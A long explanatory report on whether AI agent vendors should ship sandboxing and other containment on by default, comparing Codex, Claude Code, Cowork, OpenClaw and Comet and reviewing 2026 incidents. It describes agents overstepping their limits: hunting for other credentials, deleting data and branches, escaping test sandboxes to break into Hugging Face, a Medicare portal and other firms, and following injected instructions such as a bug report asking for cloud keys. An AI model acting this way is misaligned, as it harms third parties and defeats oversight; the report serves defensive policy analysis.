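# Should AI agent vendors be required to ship containment by default?

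## What does it mean to ship an AI agent with containment by default?

An AI agent is a product in which an AI model uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, browsing the web or sending email, with limited human involvement. A plain chatbot stops after producing an answer, whereas an agent's software passes the user's request to the model, carries out the action the model picks, feeds back the result and repeats until the task is finished. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

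Agents usually work with their users' permissions, which makes them useful and makes their errors damaging. Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach or change, enforced by software outside the model. Its most familiar form is the sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can access only the files, processes and network addresses that someone has granted it. Containment by default is on when the product is first used and stays on until someone deliberately loosens it. Some vendors ship agents this way, while others leave users to find the limits and turn them on.

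### One bug fix, twice

A developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the bug that crashes a web shop's invoice page. The shop's code is in one folder on the developer's laptop. The laptop also holds tax returns, ten years of family photos and a file of keys to the company's cloud account. The developer has also connected the agent to the company's code-hosting account and a work mailbox so it can read bug reports.

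Suppose an agent runs without containment. Its commands have the developer's own rights, and the operating system treats them like anything the developer types. The agent reads the code and runs the tests. When the disk fills up, it deletes a large folder that looks like old build output but holds the developer's photos. One test needs a database and the login fails, so the agent searches the disk for another key, finds the file of cloud keys and runs the test against the live customer database. In a bug report, a stranger tells any AI that reads it to post the cloud keys to a web address for "verification", and the agent complies. Then it tidies up by deleting some old branches (parallel versions of the code) that colleagues were still using, and emails a customer to announce the fix.

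Several of these steps have happened, though no agent is likely to take all of them in one afternoon. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. In one, its coding agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. Notebookcheck reports that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's data. The backups were deleted too, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

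Now run the bug fix again with four layers of containment in place.

File limits block the command that would delete the photos, because the developer gives the agent access only to the shop's folder. Egress control, which limits where an agent can send data over the network, stops the agent from carrying out the stranger's request. Commands inside the sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed sites. The list includes the site that supplies software packages but not the stranger's address.

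Cloud keys need a different approach because some tasks require them. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, describes a proxy that adds the real key to requests for specific hosts after those requests have left the sandbox. The agent can use the service without seeing the key, and its files contain no key to steal or misuse.

The mailbox and the code-hosting account sit on other companies' servers, where a sandbox on the laptop cannot enforce anything. Protection there has to come from permission limits, which restrict the accounts, credentials and functions the agent may use. The connection might let the agent read mail but not send it, or update one branch but not delete others. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy in the cloud version of the company's coding agent that checks which branch the agent is trying to change before attaching the real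 credential. Organisations often get permission limits wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five partner agencies in four other countries, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's.

| What the agent tries | Layer that stops it | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
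| Delete the photo folder to free disk space | File limits | Everything in the shop's own folder |
| Post the cloud keys to a stranger's address | Egress control | Any service on the approved list |
| Use a cloud key it found to reach the live database | Credentials kept outside the sandbox | Whatever the keys that the proxy adds allow |
| Delete colleagues' branches, email a customer | Permission limits on connected accounts | Whatever the connection still permits |

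The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one, because a contained agent can still write a bad fix, wreck the shop's code or leave a security hole that ships to customers. The layers also depend on each other. An agent with an open network can send out any secret it can read. An agent that can write anywhere on the disk can regain network access by altering a file that the computer will later run outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore treats file and network limits as useful only together.

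In the PocketOS case, file limits would have helped only if the token's file was outside the agent's folder, and egress control would have helped only if the hosting provider was not on the approved list. The surest protection would have been a narrower token. Someone had created the existing one to manage web domains, but it could authorise any operation.

### Where the trouble comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, sorts the risks by whether they come from the user, the model or outside attackers.

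Some users are careless, such as a developer who tells the agent to skip an annoying check or who runs a destructive command without understanding it. Others are malicious and use an agent to attack someone else's systems.

A model can overstep even when nobody wants it to. Sometimes it makes a mistake, such as treating a shared database as a test copy. Sometimes it understands the goal but pursues it in ways nobody authorized. The government agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent assigned to keep a system running, which turns off security updates because they force restarts. It is unclear whether better models reduce this problem. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions, and that some have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

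An outside attacker's typical method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content an agent reads that the agent then follows against its user's interest. The line in the stranger's bug report is an example. The attack works because the model receives its user's orders and the stranger's text in the same stream. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents, and all four put trusted and untrusted material in one shared context. Attackers can also target the agent's ordinary software. Until Anthropic fixed the flaw, a stranger's code project could include a settings file that ran commands as soon as a developer opened the project in Claude Code, before the developer could choose whether to trust the folder.

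The categories overlap in practice. In a February 2026 internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it. Among routine-looking steps, the prompt told the agent to read the cloud credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. The colleague ran it, and the agent sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 repeat trials. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that compare an action with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Blocking access to the file or the address would have stopped the leak, whoever was to blame.

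The main attraction of containment is that the same barrier holds whatever the cause of the harm. The exception is a malicious user who controls the settings, because that person will loosen the default. Default containment should therefore be judged on how well it protects against accidents, overreach and outside attacks.

### Three designs

Running the agent in a temporary container on the vendor's servers keeps it off the laptop. A container is an isolated workspace on a shared machine, and in Anthropic's chat product its files last for one session. If the bug fix ran this way, the agent would work on a copy of the shop's code and could not reach the photos, because nobody had sent them. Whatever the user uploads or connects is still exposed, and if the isolation fails, the vendor's own systems and its other customers' data are exposed too. Secrets need separate handling. OpenAI's *Agent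 approvals & security* describes how the cloud version of Codex, the company's coding agent, makes stored secrets available while the container installs software, then removes them before the agent starts. The drawback of using a container on the vendor's servers is that an agent that cannot see the user's machine can do less.

Developers often want to run an agent on their own computer with their own tools, and an operating-system sandbox lets them do that. The operating system checks each file and network request from the agent's commands, or from any program those commands start, and refuses requests outside the set limits. These checks add little delay. What remains exposed depends on how the sandbox is designed and configured. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, the text commands that run programs, but not the agent's built-in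 file tools or its local connectors to other services. Sandboxed commands can write only to the project and a few other permitted places, but by default they can read most of the disk, including credential files. If a required component is missing, commands run without a sandbox by default. On the developer's laptop, a sandboxed command therefore couldn't delete the photos but could read the cloud keys, and only egress control would stop it from sending them out.

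A local virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside the user's laptop with its own operating system. Anthropic chose this design for Claude Cowork, an agent for office workers, because the company reasoned that people who cannot read commands should not have to judge them. The user picks a folder to share with the virtual machine, and the rest of the disk stays outside, as do login credentials. An attack can still reach the chosen folder and use the approved network destinations. An outside report showed Anthropic how a malicious file in the folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's own key to Anthropic's service. The agent read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account through an Anthropic address that the product needed to function. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", the company wrote. It has since changed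 its network proxy to reject keys other than the session's own.

Companies' security software also could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and when the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product froze. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop back outside and kept only code execution inside.

### What containment is not

Vendors have other ways to make agents safer, and a law about containment would have to keep them apart.

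Training makes a model less likely to follow a hidden instruction or delete things without asking, but it can't guarantee that the model won't. Anthropic reports that on one test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5 to 6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. Written rules are weaker than training, because an instruction never to open credential files is just more text in the model's input, and later text can override it.

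Monitoring puts a checker, usually a second model, between the agent and its actions. Claude Code's "auto mode" does this, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that it had become the default for most paying subscribers. The company's guide to isolating the agent describes the checker as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". Willison writes that a sandbox, by contrast, "doesn't depend on any model's judgment". So a vendor can turn on automatic review for every user without shipping containment by default.

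An approval prompt asks the user to decide whether the agent may take a particular action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% caught a plainly dangerous command that the experimenters had inserted among routine ones. The testers might have looked harder if they had been working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with its own checker. Even so, prompts that users approve this often are a poor substitute for a barrier.

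OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes containment and approval prompts as separate controls that work together. The sandbox sets the boundary, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask before crossing it. Actions inside the sandbox need no permission, so it can spare users many prompts. But if one click can let a command out, containment still depends on the judgment of a user who may be tired.

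### Offered, on, hard to switch off, locked

People who say that an agent "has a sandbox" may mean any of four policies.

A vendor may offer containment but leave it to the user to turn on. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, reports that four leading coding agents now have a containment feature built in, but that alone doesn't show how many people use it. Claude Code's sandbox was off by default as of October 2026.

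Containment can be on by default but easy for users to turn off. On a laptop, Codex normally starts with no network access and can write only within the project. A single launch option, "yolo" for short, removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

The term "hard opt-out" has no settled meaning, but a reasonable test is that the user cannot turn containment off by accident or out of habit, and that neither the agent nor a downloaded file can turn it off for them. Claude Code partly meets this test. Once its sandbox is on, the user can switch off the file limits in personal settings, but a code project downloaded from the internet cannot. A long option name containing "dangerously" warns users but meets the test less convincingly, since people can paste it into a script once and forget about it.

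Containment is locked on when the user cannot turn it off. Some products already let employers lock it on for their staff through settings that only an administrator can change. Even then, the lock restricts the agent more than the person, who can open an ordinary terminal window and type the command the agent is forbidden to run.

Under any of these policies, a developer can loosen containment without removing it, for example by allowing one more folder or web address that the agent needs and keeping the other limits. If the product makes such small changes awkward, people will turn containment off entirely, and the default will protect fewer of them.

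### Whose duty?

Four parties have a stake in containment. The vendor is the company or project that supplies the agent, whether or not it made the underlying model. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its access. In the laptop example, the deployer is the developer's employer and the user is the developer; a freelance developer would be both. Third parties neither supplied the agent nor chose to use it, like the shop's customers, whose records are in the live database. In the PocketOS case, Cursor was the vendor, Anthropic made the model, PocketOS was both deployer and user, and the car rental companies that relied on its software were third parties.

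An AI agent ships with containment by default if its access to files, network destinations, credentials and connected accounts is limited from the first launch, without any action by the user, until the user or deployer deliberately loosens those limits. Today the deployer or the user often has to set them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, for instance, advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. A containment mandate would instead require anyone who supplies an AI agent to set the initial limits. An optional sandbox would not be enough, but the supplier would not have to prevent users from turning it off. Developers could still run an uncontained agent on their own machines, though people disagree about how difficult the law should make this.

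## Which agents are contained by default today?

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork limit file and network access from the first launch. Claude Code on a developer's own machine does not, and neither does OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects to its user's accounts. Both have a sandbox that the user must turn on. Perplexity had documented no sandbox for its AI browser, Comet, by the end of 2025. Vendors can change a default with any update, so each row below gives the date of the evidence.

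| Product and date | Files | Network | Credentials | Approval prompts | How the limits come off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on a laptop, June 2026 | Can write only to the project and temporary folders | Off for commands | No separate limit documented | To write elsewhere or use the network | One launch option removes sandbox and prompts |
| Claude Code on a laptop, November 2026 | No sandbox until the user turns it on | Same | Same | The user approves actions, or a second model checks them | Already off; a launch option also skips most prompts |
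| Claude Cowork, May 2026 | Only the folder the user picks | Approved destinations | Logins stay outside the virtual machine | Design avoids relying on users to judge commands | The user chooses what to share |
| OpenClaw, ordinary install, May 2026 | No sandbox until the user turns it on | Same | Same | Sources conflict | Already off |
| Comet, December 2025 | No limit documented | No limit documented | No limit documented | None of the kind ChatGPT Agent uses for sensitive steps | Nothing documented |

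### The coding agents

According to OpenAI, Codex recommends starting with write access in folders under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, and read-only access in other folders. Even when Codex can write to a project, the version history folder and Codex's own settings folders stay read-only. Codex searches OpenAI's stored index of web pages instead of the live web, which makes it harder for a stranger to plant instructions in the results.

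If a developer gives Codex network access because a task needs one download site, commands can reach any address on the internet. A separate filter can restrict them to chosen sites, but it is off by default. Codex's sandbox may also fail to work inside Docker, a common tool for running containers. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex inside it with full access. The company warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's own login.

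Claude Code's sandbox takes more effort to enable. In May 2026 a user had to type a command to open the sandbox menu, and on Linux had to install two extra packages first. If the packages were missing, commands ran without the sandbox after a warning, though Anthropic provided a setting that made this an error. When a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission check. A user or administrator can disable these retries.

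As of 19 November 2026, individual developers running the product on their own computers still had to opt in to its built-in sandbox, which still did not run directly on Windows, where Codex has one. Developers who use the cloud version get containment without asking for it, because Anthropic runs each session in a virtual machine and, by default, allows only listed network destinations.

### What the AI Agent Index found

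Five products are a small sample, and three of them come from two companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that people could use without programming skills and that had a large audience or a prominent developer. Twelve were chat products with tools, thirteen were platforms for automating office work, and five were browser agents.

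The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent using public documents, websites and demonstrations. They ran no experiments on the agents' behavior. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 offered substantive comments.

Of the 30 agents reviewed, 9 had documented sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation, and most of those were developer tools and browser agents. Nine of the 30 had no documented guardrails. For 7 of the 13 office platforms, the documentation described guardrails that customers could set up, but no sandboxing.

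A "None found" entry in the Index is weak evidence that a product lacks a sandbox. It means the researchers could find no public information, whereas "None" means they confirmed there was no sandbox. A company may run its agent on an isolated machine in its own data centre and never publish the fact, or tell only its business customers. Some agents also have little to reach. HubSpot's Breeze agents work mainly with a business's internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues call a natural sandbox. An undocumented sandbox is still of limited use to buyers, because they cannot check what it covers.

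The nine positive entries need to be read with as much care, since a documented sandbox may be switched off. Claude Code was the only product for which the researchers found information in all eight safety fields, and its sandbox is optional. The share of agents contained by default could therefore be lower than nine in thirty if several of those sandboxes are optional, or higher if enough companies isolate their agents without publishing it.

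ChatGPT Agent and Comet, two agents that act on websites, had very different levels of containment. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent on a virtual computer in its own data centres, limited its command line's network access and required the user's approval for steps such as a checkout. Perplexity's Comet carried out tasks without such an approval step, and users could not easily interrupt it. Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no other containment documented. Security researchers showed in 2025 that Comet could treat text on a malicious page as commands, and that crafted web addresses could extract data from services the user had connected. Preventing that extraction requires permission limits on those services or egress control.

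### OpenClaw's rise and its defaults

OpenClaw became popular a few weeks after the Index's cut-off. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released it as Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own machine, connects to email, calendars, smart-home devices and food delivery, and usually takes orders through chat apps. Censys, which scans the internet for reachable computers, saw the number of publicly visible copies grow from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January 2026. During that week the project changed its name to Moltbot after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and then to OpenClaw.

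OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a guide from mid-January, called running an agent with command access to your machine "spicy" and warned that no setup was perfectly secure. But OpenClaw left protection to the user. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, as of May 2026 the sandbox was off by default and the agent's tools ran directly on the host machine.

If a user turned containment on, the default settings were fairly strict. Tools ran in a Docker container with no network access and a separate working folder, and they did not inherit the host's environment variables, which often hold keys. The central program, called the gateway, still ran outside the container, and a setting could let chosen commands run outside it too.

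Other OpenClaw protections were also off by default. In July 2026 OpenClaw published a "hardened baseline" that turned off command execution and file tools and let users restore them selectively, but users had to copy it into their settings. As of October 2026, OpenClaw still let an agent with messaging tools send messages across conversations and services by default. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of reported OpenClaw failures, quotes a user who had connected Discord and Telegram and reported that the agent began sending messages in their Discord and Instagram without permission.

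OpenClaw tightened one default early. Its January release notes, *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), announced that the agent would no longer accept direct messages from just anyone. By October, most chat channels answered an unknown sender with a pairing code. Pairing controls who can give the agent orders by direct message, but it doesn't limit what the agent can reach once it has an order, including one hidden in an email that its owner asked it to read.

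Accounts differ on whether the agent needed approval before acting. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, reported in February that it needed none for destructive operations such as deleting files or sending data out. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a code review sympathetic to the project, counters that running tools required human confirmation by default. July's hardened baseline sets approval to "always", which suggests that the ordinary settings did not always require it, but doesn't show what they were in February.

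### Did it listen to the whole internet?

OpenClaw's gateway settings determine where it accepts connections from. When set to "loopback", it accepts them only from programs on the same machine. When set to the address 0.0.0.0, it accepts them from every network the machine belongs to, which on a rented server can include the public internet. In February 2026 the security company SecurityScorecard described OpenClaw as using 0.0.0.0 "out of the box", although Censys had reported the opposite a week earlier.

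The project's own records mostly support Censys. OpenClaw's *Remote access (SSH, tunnels, and tailnets)* (2026), dated 4 January, before the surge in use, describes the gateway as on loopback and directs people who want remote access to an encrypted tunnel. In a February release, OpenClaw still gave loopback as the default and warned users not to put the web interface on the public internet. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* found that the code in the early February version matched the documents. An ordinary install used loopback, and the gateway would not start on a wider setting without a token or password.

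Docker is the exception. The February 2026 code review found that OpenClaw's Docker configuration opened the gateway to the local network by default, and by March the Docker setup script did the same. OpenClaw's *Networking and storage* shows that the script still did so in September. It does this because a gateway on loopback inside a container cannot receive the connections that Docker forwards to it, so the user's own browser cannot reach it.

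People who started the plain Docker image without the script had that problem. In March, OpenClaw documented workarounds, and by October it had changed the default. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a gateway that detects it is in a container now listens on 0.0.0.0 unless the user sets otherwise, while one on an ordinary machine still listens on loopback. Both require authentication by default.

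SecurityScorecard's claim was therefore wrong for an ordinary install and roughly right for the Docker setup, although strangers could connect to the latter only if the surrounding network allowed it. The later change shows that defaults don't always get stricter, since it loosened this one because the closed setting stopped the product from working.

### How many installations were exposed?

If ordinary installs were closed to outsiders, something else must have exposed the tens of thousands that were open. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, lists faulty Docker configuration, cloud deployment and the user's own choice as explanations. SecurityScorecard found 45% of the exposed installations on Alibaba's cloud service, which is consistent with cloud deployment being a cause. People who run an assistant on a rented server need to reach it remotely, and opening the gateway is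 quicker than setting up a tunnel.

Some users also placed a web server in front of the gateway without adjusting a particular setting. Until OpenClaw fixed a software fault, the gateway in these setups could mistake every outside visitor for someone on the same machine and let them skip the login.

The earliest report concerned hundreds of installations whose control pages were open on the internet. According to MITRE, a researcher found the pages on 25 January 2026 and could read the keys to connected services. By prompting an agent through its chat window, the researcher gained full control of the container the agent ran in.

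Later counts were far larger, and they vary with the date and the method:

- Censys counted 21,639 on 31 January by searching for web pages titled with the project's two earlier names. Most of them still asked visitors for a token.
- SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 in early February, on 28,663 internet addresses, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported. It recognised installations by their icons, security certificates and domain names.
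- SecurityScorecard's February count later reached 135,000, according to CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).
- A Censys search that CyberDesserts ran on 31 March, for the product's technical fingerprint on four ports, returned 63,070.
- *ASTELD* cites more than 500,000 for late March, a figure it takes from other reports.

The figure of 63,070 is the easiest to check because CyberDesserts published the search behind it. The figure of 500,000 is about eight times as large for almost the same date, so the two almost certainly measured different things. CyberDesserts interprets the change from 135,000 to 63,070 as a 53% fall in six weeks and attributes it to the publicity. Some fall is plausible, but those two figures come from different companies' scans.

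A count of exposed installations also doesn't show how many an attacker could have taken over. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts the vulnerable share at 35.4%, while Infosecurity Magazine reported 63% from the same company. Much of the vulnerability came from outdated software. In the February scan, 78% of exposed installations still carried one of the project's two earlier names, and the project had already released fixes for the flaws SecurityScorecard cited.

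*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* sorted the weaknesses behind reported failures by type. The largest category, access, made up 35.3%. It combines open gateways and weak logins with permissive defaults and agents that exceeded their permissions, so there is no separate figure for defaults. Leaked keys, chats and other data made up 18.4%, and injected instructions 16.7%. These figures cover only what people reported, and an agent that quietly exceeds its permissions may go unreported.

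Closing the gateway to the internet removes an installation from the next scan, but if the sandbox is still off, the agent can reach everything on the machine that it could before.

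## Who is harmed when an agent goes beyond its task?

The case for a containment mandate assumes that much of the harm falls on outsiders, and most of the victims in the best-documented incidents of 2026 were third parties. But AI companies were running almost all of these agents themselves, in tests or internal research, so a rule about the default settings of products on sale would not have applied to them. In the clearest case involving a product on sale, the deployer was harmed first, and its customers were harmed with it.

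| Incident | Who ran the agent | Who lost, and what | Could a limit in a shipped product have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, in a test | Hugging Face: private data and credentials. OpenAI: an outage and a break-in to its research systems | No |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, for internal research | The Australian government: unpublished files and staff time | No |
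| Company that shared a name with a test target, 2026 | Anthropic, in a test | The company and its users: copied data and deleted records | No |
| Malicious software package, 2026 | Anthropic, in a test | The owners of 15 systems, above all a security company | No |
| Two other break-ins, 2026 | Anthropic, in tests | The owners of unrelated accounts and systems | No |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | PocketOS, using Cursor | PocketOS: deleted data and a 30-hour outage. Car rental companies: the use of their software | Possibly |

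### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, mainly one it had built for internal research, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents these were, reports that they accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they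 had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users rely on, but it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

The agents also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and got into accounts on four more public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). OpenAI was a victim too. Its agents had already overloaded an internal software service until it went down on 4 July, and they later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its own customers' data.

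None of this effort improved the agents' test scores. Many had found the correct answer days earlier and kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The $100 million is a demand and shouldn't be read as an estimate of the damage. Delangue chose not to sue (TechSpot, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*), but a lawsuit over the hack asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from doing it again. OpenAI calls the suit without merit, according to a September report (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Who would have to pay in such a case is unsettled (Stan,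 2026, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*).

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. By OpenAI's account, the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything.

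The Australian government lost mostly staff time. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had to confirm the weakness, look for signs of a wider intrusion and strengthen its systems, with some analysts working overnight. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised. The government then set up a taskforce and ordered a review. Taxpayers presumably paid for all of this. The review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, concluded that the breach mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness.

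OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach added to the risk. The company had documented the breach internally by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, when it wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. For almost twelve weeks, the agency didn't know about the security hole in its portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of inbox (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

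### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In a common type of security test, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, gave them access. The models then attacked real organisations.

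Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage that Anthropic had identified by July when it attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

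Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

In one of the other two cases, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task.

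Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations before its July report, and neither had noticed anything. The company was working with them on repairs, but the report doesn't give the cost of the damage or identify who was paying.

Similar cases have come from other testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave it internet access. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

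### Why a rule on product defaults would have missed them

A containment mandate for products would not have prevented any of these breaches. The labs and their testers were running models in their own environments to measure what the models could do, often without the safeguards that customers get. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the models in the Hugging Face case lacked "the same type of safeguards" as its public ones, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal also lacked them.

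Containment was still relevant. The agents got past OpenAI's, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the isolation it intended had worked. These are good reasons to require AI companies to secure their test environments, but that duty would be separate from a duty to ship coding agents with the sandbox switched on.

Anthropic also checked whether safeguards in its products would have stopped its first three incidents. It found that the filters on one public model, which look for hacking, would have blocked all three, and that the checker in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Both safeguards are forms of monitoring, which a containment mandate would not require.

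Supporters of a mandate can reply that some of the models in these tests were also on sale, and that a customer's agent could do the same damage. Anthropic thinks this unlikely in ordinary use, because customers don't usually tell the model to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare breach weakens that argument, at least for OpenAI's agents, because nobody had told the agent to attack anything. It had been given a research task that any customer might set, so the breach is the most relevant of these cases to products.

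But it is also a hard case for default containment. An agent that researches public spending needs the web, and a government statistics site is the kind of address its user would approve. Egress control has little effect on what an agent does at an address it is allowed to contact. Limiting the agent to reading pages might have worked better, but it would also have stopped the agent from filling in the search forms that many statistics sites depend on.

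### When the deployer loses

PocketOS suffered the most direct loss when a commercially available coding agent it was using deleted its data. The car rental companies that relied on PocketOS's software were also affected, though they had not chosen the agent or decided what it could access.

Unlike the laboratory cases, this incident could have been prevented by a default in a shipped product, depending on where the access token was stored.

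Some accidents harm only the organisation that deployed the agent. When Anthropic's coding agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server, the people who lost work were at Anthropic, which was both vendor and deployer. Such a company has its own reasons to tighten the agent's permissions, so these accidents are a weaker argument for a mandate than the harm to the rental companies, even if they are far more common.

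### How the harm spreads to outsiders

An agent that never leaves its deployer's systems can still harm people elsewhere, because companies hold other people's data. If an agent leaks a shop's customer database, the shop has to investigate and apologise, but the customers face the fraud and may never learn where the thief got their details. In the Opus 4.7 case, some of the data the model downloaded belonged to the company's users, who had even less chance than the company of noticing the breach.

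Someone who hijacks an agent, through prompt injection or a control page left open to the internet as on some OpenClaw installations, can use any account the owner has connected to it. The attacker can then email the owner's contacts under a name they trust. The owner may lose little, since the attacker wants the account to keep working, and most of the damage falls on the people who receive the messages.

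None of the incidents in the table began with a hijacked agent, so the evidence for this route comes mainly from researchers' demonstrations. But in a comparable incident, OpenAI's agents found nothing useful in the Modal customer's application and kept their access as a base for later attacks on others.

Harm can spread furthest from its source through shared software. The security company's scanner installed Mythos 5's package because it routinely installs new packages from PyPI, not because Mythos 5 had targeted the company. Within an hour, 15 systems ran the code, and many more might have done so if PyPI's security systems hadn't removed it. A coding agent in ordinary use could spread malicious code in the same way if it added a bad component to a program that other people install. Egress control could stop an agent from publishing software itself, but it couldn't stop a developer who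 trusts the agent's work from publishing it.

### Why nobody can give a reliable count

Anthropic provides the closest thing to a rate for these incidents. It first searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found unauthorised access to real systems in six, or about one in 23,500. That search missed some relevant records, including those containing the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, used an automatic filter to select 9.2 million and had Claude review those. It found no further cases as serious as the four, but this does not establish how many less serious cases there were.

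This rate can't be applied to customers' agents. Anthropic instructed the models to break into something, removed safeguards and wrongly told them they were offline. Most customers do none of these things, but they do give agents access to real files and accounts, which the test models didn't have.

OpenAI's list is harder to interpret. The company published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, including two that it classed as critical and had taken months to discover or disclose (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The list includes only the cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so a company that searched less thoroughly would have a shorter list and look safer.

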